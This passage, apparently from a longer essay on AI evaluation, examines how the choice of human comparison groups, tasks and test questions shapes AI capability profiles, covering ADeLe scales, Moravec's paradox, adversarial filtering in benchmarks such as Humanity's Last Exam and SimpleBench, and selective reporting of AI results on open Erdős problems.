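The alternative is to describe each question by how many people in the world could answer it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) laid the groundwork with a method called ADeLe, which rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover features that can make any task harder, namely how long it takes (called Volume) and how unusual it is. A language model assigns the levels by following written descriptions. A system's level on each scale is based on how its success rate falls as the demand rises. A system at level 2 on a scale will probably fail a question that demands level 4, however strong it is on other scales.

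The levels are logarithmic. As a rule of thumb, the share of people who can answer a question at level l is

1 / 10^(l − 1)

Almost everyone can therefore answer a question at level 1, one person in ten at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. The scale has base 10. The formal definition is slightly different. A question's level is the lowest l for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who gets it right. Zhou and colleagues write "highest", but they must mean "lowest", since a larger group is always more likely to include such a person. A question that 3% of people can answer is at level 2 by this definition.

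Zhou and colleagues derived the base from the knowledge scales. They matched the five levels to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education, looked at how many people reach each stage and how specialized they become, and chose a factor of about ten per level. They then applied that factor to all the other scales. But raising the attention level by one might make a task too hard for far more people, or far fewer, than raising the knowledge level by one.

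Romero and colleagues used a language model to estimate what share of the world population could correctly answer questions from five sets of human tests. For each question, they told the model who had taken the test and how many had answered correctly. For example, 19% of 15-year-olds in an international school survey correctly answered a question about the length of a man's footsteps. To estimate the rate for the whole world, the model had to allow for differences in age, schooling and health, and for how much adults forget after leaving school.

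The researchers converted each estimated success rate p into an empirical difficulty level:

empirical level = −log₁₀(p / √10)

For each scale, they took the questions on which that demand was the highest or tied for highest, averaged the empirical difficulty at each ADeLe level, and fitted a straight line. A line with slope m gives a base of 10^m, so a slope of 1 would confirm the original base of 10. The last column of this table is a new calculation. It cubes the fitted base to give the factor by which the share of people who succeed falls between level 1 and level 4.

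| Scale | Base | Fall in success, level 1 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumption for every scale | 10 | 1,000 times |
| Volume | 31.95 | about 32,600 times |
| Attention | 17.19 | about 5,100 times |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | about 130 times |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | about 4 times |

Romero and colleagues describe the base for Comprehension as about 1. A base of exactly 1 would mean that level 4 questions stump no more people than level 1 questions.

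These bases could completely change a profile. A system at level 4 on all four scales looks perfectly even under the original assumption. With the fitted bases, its ability to handle long tasks would be extraordinarily rare among people, while its comprehension would be fairly common. A system at level 2 for Volume and level 4 for Comprehension looks much weaker at long tasks, but that may be its more unusual ability. Counting from level 1, the one step in Volume makes success 32 times rarer, while the three steps in Comprehension make it only four times rarer.

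Those numbers are not yet reliable enough to correct a real profile. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the line for Comprehension explains only 43% of the variation in its averages. The line for understanding other people's minds slopes the wrong way, probably because there were too few hard questions.

A deeper problem is that language models do the extrapolating, and nobody has tested a random sample of humanity to check their estimates against. Romero and colleagues instead tested the models on the easier task of extrapolating from a subgroup of test-takers to everyone who took the same test. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren's mathematics and science. On TIMSS, it would have been better to use the subgroups' unadjusted success rates, which had a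 correlation of 0.83 with the true rates, than the models' estimates, which had correlations of 0.53 to 0.71.

The errors on TIMSS also differed between groups of countries. In a cluster of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, the correlation was about 0.59. In another, which included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02. Romero and colleagues see this difference as a useful measure of cultural distance. It is also a serious defect in a method for estimating what the whole world can do, because most people live outside the countries where the method works best. It is plausible that the scales need different bases, but the particular bases need support from human data from many more places.

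The world population is a strange comparison group because it includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this may make "human level" easier for AI to reach than a baseline of healthy, educated adults would. But they argue that the population only sets the scale's units, and that anyone can then place lawyers or 15-year-olds on the scale and compare the AI with them.

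### Matching the group to the claim

A study claiming that AI can replace experts should compare it with people who do the job, working with their usual tools and time. Martínez recommended comparing GPT-4 with people who passed the bar exam if the percentile was meant to show how it compared with lawyers, and with first-time takers otherwise. Even people who passed are an imperfect substitute, because they took the exam without the books and colleagues a lawyer can consult at work. The 34% that people outside the field scored on GPQA makes models look good, but it is irrelevant to a claim about graduate-level science.

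Claims about typical people need a representative sample, and online workers are not one. An expert baseline would be just as misleading for these claims, because a model that does worse than professional chemists may still answer chemistry questions better than most people could on their own.

A claim about generality compares a system's standing across tasks, so the people it is compared with have to be the same for every task, or at least be placed on a common scale. Almost anyone would look very uneven against separate experts in each subject, as a lawyer would if compared with lawyers in law and physicists in physics. The AIME and ARC-AGI-1 results have the same flaw as evidence of how uneven Gemini 2.5 Pro was, although they show that it beat the average contest student at mathematics and lost to the average online worker at puzzles.

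## Choosing which tasks to compare, and Moravec's paradox

Even when an AI system is compared with the right people, an unrepresentative selection of tasks gives a misleading picture of what it can do. Moravec's paradox, the best-known general claim about AI's strengths and weaknesses, may owe some of its appeal to such a selection. The original version comes from *Mind Children* (1988), where Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People who cite the paradox today often mean the broader claim that tasks that are hard for humans are easy for AI, and tasks that are easy for humans are hard for AI.

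Under the broad version of Moravec's paradox, AI systems are likely to be strong at tasks people find hard and weak at tasks people do without effort. Anyone could therefore predict the shape of any system's capability profile by listing both kinds of task.

### Why seeing might be harder than chess

Moravec (1991) gave an evolutionary explanation in *The Universal Robot*. He argued that for hundreds of millions of years, humans and their ancestors had depended on seeing and moving to survive, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They don't notice how impressive their eyesight is because everyone has it, as do most animals.

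Moravec also tried to quantify the difference. By comparing circuits in the retina with computer-vision programs that did similar work, he estimated that matching a retina would take a billion calculations per second, the full power of a leading supercomputer at the time. In arithmetic, computers were far ahead of people. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits and got every digit after the 527th wrong, whereas a computer in 1989 produced more than a billion digits within months. Moravec reckoned that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

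### The tasks nobody discusses

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested the claim. A test would need a sample of tasks, and Narayanan thinks AI researchers implicitly draw theirs from the problems they find interesting. His examples fill four cells:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
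| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Tasks that are easy for both humans and AI are too dull to discuss, and few serious researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, because they offer so little progress. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Soccer is interesting because people prove that it can be done, and web search because it saves people so much work. Someone who considers only these tasks will see a strong negative correlation between human and AI difficulty.

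Researchers do tend to study tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, deliberately studies problems that are easy for people, including famous puzzles rewritten so that the solution is trivial. This is a reasonable way to learn how models fail, but it cannot show how often they fail at easy tasks in general.

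To see how strong the effect can be, suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each cell, and researchers discuss all 50 tasks in the two interesting cells but only 5 from each of the other two.

| | All tasks | Tasks under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 25 | 5 |
| Easy for people, hard for AI | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people, easy for AI | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for both | 25 | 5 |
| Correlation | 0 | −0.67 |

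For a table like this, in which half the tasks are easy for people and half are easy for AI, the correlation is

(easy for both × hard for both − product of the other two cells) / (half the number of tasks)²

For the tasks under discussion, the correlation is (5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / 30² = −600 / 900, or about −0.67. If researchers discuss a share r of the uninteresting tasks, the correlation is −(1 − r) / (1 + r), so even discussing half of them would produce a correlation of about −0.33.

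Selection can also reverse a real relationship. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 were easy for both humans and AI, 40 were hard for both, 10 were easy only for humans and 10 were easy only for AI. The correlation between human and AI difficulty would be +0.60. If people discussed all 20 tasks on which humans and AI differed but only one in five of the others, the correlation among the discussed tasks would be −0.11.

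The same AI also looks more jagged when we compare only the tasks under discussion. If we score each task 1 for success and 0 for failure and subtract the human score from the AI score, the standard deviation of the differences in the first example is 0.71 across all 100 tasks and 0.91 across the 60 under discussion.

### Does human difficulty predict AI failure?

The calculation shows only that selection could have created the paradox. If the broad version were true of individual questions, models should do better on the ones people find harder. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested something close to this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), using 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Their questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on people's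 estimates of how likely an average person was to get it wrong.

In nearly every combination of model family and subject, accuracy fell as questions became more difficult for humans. But there was seldom a range of easy questions that the models answered without mistakes. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. These models are long out of date, and the study left out systems that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques.

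Newer studies mostly find a weaker relationship in the same direction. Several report a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings for mathematics problems and models' accuracy, so models tended to do worse on problems that people rated as harder. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) used questions from two American medical licensing exams and compared their difficulty for human candidates with signals such as the probability a model gave to the right answer. The best signals had correlations of about 0.33 on one exam and 0.39 on the other. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), the best-matching set of school reading questions had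 correlations of 0.32 to 0.56, depending on the model, and other sets had lower ones. In *SciPredict* (2026), models also did better on scientific predictions that human experts rated as easier.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many earlier results, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed with each other on a question and how well AI graders did on it. This is weaker evidence about difficulty, because graders may also disagree when the marking instructions are vague.

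The closest match between how hard tasks are for models and how long they take people comes from *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues estimated difficulty purely from which models succeeded, then compared it with the logarithm of the time people needed. On 170 tasks collected by METR, mostly in software, R² was 0.81, equivalent to a correlation of 0.90. On a set of cybersecurity challenges, R² was 0.45, a correlation of about 0.67. They left out the cybersecurity challenges that no model solved, because they could not estimate the difficulty of those reliably. METR's tasks range from single computer operations to AI research projects, which makes a high correlation easier to get than on an exam whose questions are all aimed at the same candidates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) acknowledges that the match is imperfect even on METR's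 tasks.

People and a model can find the same tasks relatively hard even when the model is far more likely to solve them. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorted Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. One mid-sized model solved 18% of the puzzles for which all three judgments were wrong and 47% of those for which all three were correct, with its success rate rising steadily in between. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three judgments were wrong.

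Models also fail in ways that human difficulty does not predict. In the word puzzles in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found the words "loll" and "illicit", while the models missed each about 98% of the time. The models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, although the two comparisons used different units.

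### Comparing different kinds of task

The evidence across kinds of task is more mixed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI agents can complete long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from several applications. It counts a task as easy for people if a skilled user needs less than half an hour, and as hard if one needs more than two hours. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, but only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. In some short tasks, for example, the agent had to close a moving pop-up, which had moved by the time the agent clicked.

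The second figure probably rests on a single task, so it supports the paradox less strongly than it seems to. If all 108 tasks are in the comparison, the only split that fits the published percentages is 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard, and 11.1% of the 9 easy tasks is one task. The benchmark has so few easy tasks because its designers wanted long ones. In its predecessor, the median task took a person about two minutes, and leading agents now complete 79 to 83% of the tasks. Most of the computer tasks that are easy for both people and AI are therefore in the old benchmark, and a comparison that uses only the new one leaves them out.

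*CogToM* (2026) tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want or perceive. On most of its tasks, models' average accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answers. On a few tasks, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time but the models averaged only 30 to 80%, scoring lowest on tasks about perception. *CogToM* presents these few tasks as an example of Moravec's paradox, but most of the tasks on the same chart contradict the broad version of the paradox.

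*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models that can process images with children on six cognitive tasks. The tasks that were harder for the children tended to be harder for the models, although the models did very well on vocabulary and very badly on mental rotation (imagining an object turned around). Six tasks are too few to settle much, but these results don't support a general reversal in which tasks that are easy for children are hard for models and vice versa.

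*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) does show a reversal, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 categories of question. Models did best on mathematics and algorithms and worst on vision, and people did the opposite. But the exam contains only questions written to make models fail. A mathematics question probably has to be harder than a vision question for a model to fail it, which also makes it harder for people. That could produce much of the negative correlation even if ordinary questions show no such pattern.

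### How two orderings can agree and disagree

Human and AI difficulty can match within each kind of task and still look opposite when someone combines the kinds. In this invented example, the percentages are success rates:

| Task | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, short | 60 | 98 |
| Multiplication, medium | 50 | 95 |
| Multiplication, long | 40 | 92 |
| Following a line through a tangle, simple | 98 | 60 |
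| Following a line through a tangle, medium | 95 | 50 |
| Following a line through a tangle, dense | 92 | 40 |

Longer multiplications and denser tangles are harder for both people and the AI, so the correlation within each kind of task is +1. Across all six tasks it is −0.90. The sign changes because total covariance, the quantity that determines the sign of a correlation, has two parts when the kinds are equally large:

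total covariance = average covariance within kinds + covariance between the averages of the kinds

In this case, the result is 20 − 506 = −486. The AI's lead in multiplication and its deficit with tangles are far larger than the differences between easy and hard versions of the same task.

If we fill the two cells that Narayanan says researchers neglect, adding three tasks on which everyone scores 99% and three on which everyone scores 1%, the correlation across all 12 tasks becomes +0.68. The original six results are unchanged, so the AI is still far better than people at multiplication and far worse with tangles. A correlation across kinds of task therefore depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind are included.

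Real data are less consistent. In *LEVANTE-bench*, models and children mostly agreed on which items within a task were harder, but only weakly, and sometimes the order reversed. For example, children found flat shapes easier to rotate mentally than three-dimensional ones, while models did better with the three-dimensional ones. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models can preserve much of the human ordering of exam questions, but that the extent varies widely between subjects and tests. Knowing which questions people find hard gives a rough idea of where a model will fail within a subject, but not of how well it will do in another subject.

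### What survives of Moravec's claim

Narayanan's objection is stronger against the broad version of the paradox than against Moravec's own. Moravec compared two groups of abilities, so his claim did not require a negative correlation across all possible tasks. He even listed chess and proving theorems as areas where computers and people were about equal.

The original researchers also did not choose to study vision and movement because machines were bad at them. In *Mobile Robots* (1984), Moravec writes that they began attaching cameras and arms to computers around 1965, when success with games and theorems had made them confident. They gave the machines an easy version of the problem, bright blocks on a dark table. The computers were more powerful and the programs larger than those that had mastered calculus problems, but the machines could only "sometimes, with luck" find and grab a block.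 A robot at Stanford later took about five hours to cross a large room, stopping to compute for 15 minutes before every metre. The gap surprised the researchers, and a selection effect does not explain why their prediction failed.

Robotics remained difficult for decades. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec wrote that his near-term forecasts from 1988 had held up well, with one big exception: there were still no mobile robots to help around the house. He said this was partly because the simple robots of the 1980s had not attracted customers and the companies behind them had failed.

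In 2026, leading models also did far worse than people on some visual tasks that people find easy. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting connected shapes, while the best of six leading models got 10.6%. These results don't show how common such tasks are.

The evolutionary explanation is weaker than the observation. The essay *On Jaggedness* (2026) points out that AI has steadily been matching or overtaking people at recognizing faces, producing language and understanding others, all of which our ancestors needed. The theory-of-mind results in *CogToM* fit this argument fairly well. Narayanan doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate, recent skill and suspects it depends on the older abilities.

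Moravec's argument about computing has held up better. A task can feel easy because the brain does a huge amount of unconscious work, so the effort we feel is a bad guide to how much computing a machine will need. Moravec expected computer hardware to catch up with even the best-developed human abilities within 50 years. Narayanan uses the breakthrough in computer vision around 2012 as evidence against relying on the paradox. He notes that the main ideas had existed since the 1980s and that progress had to wait for graphics chips. But if Moravec was right about computing, computer vision would have had to wait a long time for faster hardware.

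The argument still can't be used to predict how long any particular gap will last. Moravec based his estimates on imitating nerve circuits, and he acknowledges in a later essay, *ripples and puddles*, that a more abstract program might need far less computing power. Narayanan adds that self-driving cars are already on the road, so it would be a mistake to assume machines will be slow to master the physical world.

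### Drawing a fair sample of tasks

A fair sample needs a sampling frame, which is a list of the tasks that a claim covers. Testers should write this list before seeing any scores, then choose tasks from it at random. They can take more tasks from some groups than others if they correct for it afterwards. In the example with 60 tasks, counting each of the ten uninteresting tasks five times brings the correlation back to zero, if those ten were chosen at random. But testers need the list to know that only one in five uninteresting tasks was kept, and they can't make the correction without knowing that.

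Occupational task lists are a natural basis for claims about work. GDPval, one of the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, covers 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the US economy. It follows official definitions of the occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks. Occupational lists leave out unpaid activities and skills so basic that nobody lists them, such as recognizing a colleague. They also miss peaks in AI capability, such as reading a million documents in an afternoon, because jobs consist of things people can do. Benchmarks based on files and text omit the physical parts of jobs too.

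Usage logs record what people ask AI to do and how often, so they are a better frame for claims about what users will experience. Like a framework of deployed impacts, they leave out tasks that people have never tried with AI or have given up on. If users in the four-cell example brought only the 50 tasks that the AI does well, the log would contain no gaps. Logs also miss tasks that are quicker to do than to describe, many of which are probably easy for both people and AI. Testers could recover some of the missing tasks by asking users what they did without AI that day, and why.

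Building tasks from real workflows creates other problems. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that complete professional workflows are rarely public because they often involve sensitive data. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were expensive, and questionnaires produced few usable ones. About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators who drew on online tutorials, Reddit discussions and their own work. The benchmark excludes tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous, and the paper acknowledges that some occupations are underrepresented because their work is hard to recreate and score.

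Testers need tasks with a definite score, whatever frame they use. This excludes many tasks that are hard for both people and AI, such as translating an undeciphered script. Testers can at least report how many tasks they removed at each stage and why, so that readers can judge whether the missing ones would have changed the profile.

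## Choosing the test questions: failure hunting and showcase selection

Even after testers settle on a task, their choice of questions alone can create a gap or a peak. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. It would score 0% on a test of the 100 it missed and 100% in a demonstration that used only questions it got right. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, noted that someone could build a benchmark entirely from any imperfect model's errors.

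Benchmark designers often drop the questions that current models can answer, and AI companies often announce the problems their models solved without listing the others they tried.

### Keeping what the model gets wrong

Adversarial filtering means keeping only the questions that chosen models get wrong. Designers do it because a test that every leading model passes can't show which of them is better.

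To see what it does to a score, take 10,000 questions. On 9,000 of them a model has a 1% chance of error, and on the other 1,000 it has a 30% chance, so its average error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. A tester now asks every question four times and keeps those with at least one wrong answer. A question with error rate e stays in with probability

1 − (1 − e)⁴

| | Questions | Error rate | Chance of being kept | Questions kept |
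|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 9,000 | 1% | 3.9% | 355 |
| Harder questions | 1,000 | 30% | 76% | 760 |
| All | 10,000 | 3.9% | 11.1% | 1,115 |

If the model tries the 1,115 surviving questions again, it gets about 21% of them wrong, more than five times its true error rate. If the tester instead reported the four attempts used for the filtering, the figure would be even higher, 35%, because those attempts include some bad luck that won't recur.

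Suppose a second model also has an overall error rate of 3.9%, but the questions that are hard for it are unrelated to those that are hard for the first model. It will get only 3.9% of the surviving questions wrong, so the test will put two equally good models 17 points apart. If exactly the same questions were hard for both models, both would have an error rate of 21% on these questions, and the comparison would be fair. Most real pairs of models probably fall somewhere in between.

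Bowman and Dahl argued in 2021 that adversarial filtering can reward developers for making models that are different but no better, since a model can top the ranking by making different errors from the filtering model. They also warned that the filter may remove all the questions that test a skill the task requires, because the filtering model has already mastered that skill.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effects of filtering four existing test sets with each of 18 language models in turn. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions, removed the questions the classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the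 strongest model, none scored above 45%, while guessing would give about 33%.

Nearly every model ranked several places lower on questions it had helped filter, and none ranked higher. Human annotators also disagreed most on the questions that survived filtering, so some of the added difficulty may come from ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys. These models were tiny by current standards, and the effects may differ in size for newer ones, but the mechanism should still apply because it depends only on models making different mistakes.

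### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited nearly 1,000 specialists to write them and offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

Before submitting a question, the writer had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two models related to o1 if the question had no images. If the question called for an exact answer, all the models had to get it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met these conditions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve these questions, and a second round of review determined which ones went into the exam.

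These are the first published scores, in per cent, on the questions without images:

| In the panel | Score | Not in the panel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | Grok 2 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 |
| o1 | 7.8 | o3-mini | 13.4 |

The scores in the left half of the table are almost no guide to how much academic knowledge those models had, because each model had got every exact-answer question wrong during the screening and could hardly score well a few weeks later. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design". University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) says more bluntly that "the low scores were the point". Phan and colleagues attribute the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of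 progress.

Models outside the panel averaged 7.9%, compared with 4.8% for those in it. Screening that put the panel at a disadvantage would produce a gap in this direction, but o3-mini accounts for more than half of the difference and may simply have been a better model. Grok 2 was not used in the screening either, and it scored only 3.2%. The screening therefore found questions that were hard for models in general, not only ones that exposed the panel's particular weaknesses.

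The screening can also hide unevenness between subjects. Writers in every field had to find questions that the panel couldn't answer, which pushed all the panel's scores towards zero. o1's scores were fairly similar across eight subject groups, ranging from 4.8% to 10.0%. But if mathematicians had needed twenty tries to find a question it couldn't answer and classicists only two, the difference would have affected the number of rejected questions, not the scores. The scores of o3-mini, which was not in the panel, varied much more, from 5.2% in the humanities to 18.6% in mathematics.

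Scores have since risen a long way. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) cites a result from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 59.1% in September 2026. Much of that rise must be real progress, because a model could not answer more than half of these questions correctly by luck. But scores started near zero because of the screening.

### Failures that go viral

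People also filter questions when they choose what to share on social media, and they leave no record of what they pass over. The chatbots' advice to walk to the repair shop spread because it was absurd, whereas people rarely share screenshots of sensible directions. If a chatbot answered one simple question in 10,000 foolishly and people asked it ten million simple questions a day, it would give 1,000 foolish answers a day. A chatbot ten times as reliable would still give 100, which is plenty for people to keep sharing. The number of viral failures is therefore a poor guide to how often a model fails or whether it is improving.

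A viral failure is still a good reason to investigate. A tester can repeat the question in fresh conversations, write variations before seeing any answers to them, and give the same set to people. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes this as the usual course of research, in which simple tests reveal a glaring failure and larger evaluations then check how general it is. The larger evaluation gives a failure rate for that kind of question, but not for simple questions in general.

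### Questions meant to be easy for people

Some benchmarks collect such failures deliberately. SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the designers wanted questions that people would find relatively easy and the models of the time would find hard. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, its creator, Philip of the YouTube channel AI Explained, wrote that people could score over 90% and leading models less than 50%. The designers chose the questions to produce this gap, so it isn't evidence that models are generally bad at everyday reasoning.

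Models have since passed SimpleBench's human baseline of 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 the leaderboard listed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. Mikhail Doroshenko, who writes a benchmark-tracking newsletter, recorded 81.9% for Claude Fable in June 2026. Tabbit, a browser company, copied the leaderboard on 8 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%. The title of SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* therefore appears to be out of date, and in November its introduction still gave 81.9% as the top score.

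The best models now appear to do about as well as the nine people in the human baseline on questions designed to trip models up. Those people answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, even before allowing for differences between people, so it would be rash to call the new scores superhuman.

The software company Salesforce built a similar set of 225 questions called SIMPLE. Its paper *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* argues that a benchmark for jaggedness should focus on problems that are fairly easy for people but that models still get wrong. One question is the old puzzle about ferrying a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river, but with a boat that holds all three at once. Two leading models of the time gave the traditional solution with its many crossings.

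Salesforce defined "easy" generously for SIMPLE, including questions that it expected at least 10% of high-school students to solve in an hour with pen and paper. Most of the questions are easier than that. Salesforce found that models did worse on SIMPLE than on other school-level benchmarks, which was inevitable if its designers were looking for questions that models got wrong. Performance improved by about 30% with the arrival of reasoning models, but the published results stop at o3-mini, an early-2025 model, so they don't show how current models would do.

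### How many problems did the AI try?

Showcase selection does the opposite by picking out successes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so there is no doubt that the model could solve these ten problems.

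The ten solutions do not show how often Astra solves such problems. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that it did not disclose how many. Ten solutions would be a 50% success rate if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, and 1% if it had tried 1,000. The reported cost of less than $2,000 for each solved problem is just as hard to interpret because, as Willison (2026) remarked in *1st August 2026*, there was no news on how many problems had used the same amount without being solved.

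The mathematician Terence Tao described the general problem in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote Tao in *FrontierMath Erdős* and try to count the failures as well as the successes. Bloom runs a website that catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom selected the 68 that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. Five models then had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to deliver a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

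A few other projects also report how many problems the AI faced:

| Problems | System | Attempted | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems listed as open | Aletheia | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Erdős statements already written in Lean | AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Bloom's selection of open Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| First Proof, round one | OpenAI internal model | 10 | at least 5 | at least 50% |
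| First Proof, round two | Four systems combined | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The figure for Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, comes from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) and counts only the open problems it solved autonomously. Another figure, 13 out of 700, is higher because it includes answers that Aletheia found in existing publications. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, and adds that nobody had checked whether all 700 problems were open. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine results from AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, include parts and variants of problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved only four whole problems.

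First Proof uses problems whose proofs mathematicians have found but not published. Its success rates are much higher, probably largely because every problem is known to have a fairly short proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran its model on all ten problems in the first round. Experts thought at least five of the proofs were likely to be correct, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*. For the second round, the table counts a problem as solved if any of four systems received a passing grade for it, so it is possible that no single system reached 70%.

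The rates in the table therefore can't rank the systems, and a low rate doesn't show that a system is weak at mathematics. No mathematician had solved any of Bloom's 68 problems, in many cases after decades of effort. A list of open problems has passed through a severe adversarial filter, since a problem is removed as soon as any person or machine solves it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. Including those problems would raise AI's total to between 5 of 71 and 7 of 73, or 7 to 10%, though different systems solved them with an unknown number of tries.

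The Lean requirement may lower the rate further. An OpenAI model's solution to another famous Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before writing a version that Lean accepts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems with known answers. That is 95 points above the 3% on Bloom's list. Mathematicians chose the Tier 4 problems from those they could solve, while Bloom chose from those that nobody had solved, so a model that is excellent at both kinds of work could still get these two scores.

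### What one success proves

One verified success proves that a system has an ability, at least with the set-up and budget used. It does not show how often the system would succeed again on the same problem or similar ones.

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. The model solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems. Someone writing a press release could truthfully report that the model had solved five important open problems, that it had solved 5 of 68 problems, or that it had succeeded in about 14 of some 200 attempts. Neither ratio gives the chance of success on any particular problem, which seems to have been close to 100% for two problems and very low for most.

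Counting the failures also raises the cost per solved problem. The two solutions in the main run cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and solved five problems.

One system's success also doesn't guarantee another's. AlphaProof Nexus solved Erdős problem 125, but in *h1* (2026), a study of a different theorem-proving system, all 16 runs on that problem failed. They ended in timeouts in the Lean software, so the cause may have been technical. The study still counts them as failures, so readers can see a success rate of zero on a problem that a showcase would have left out.

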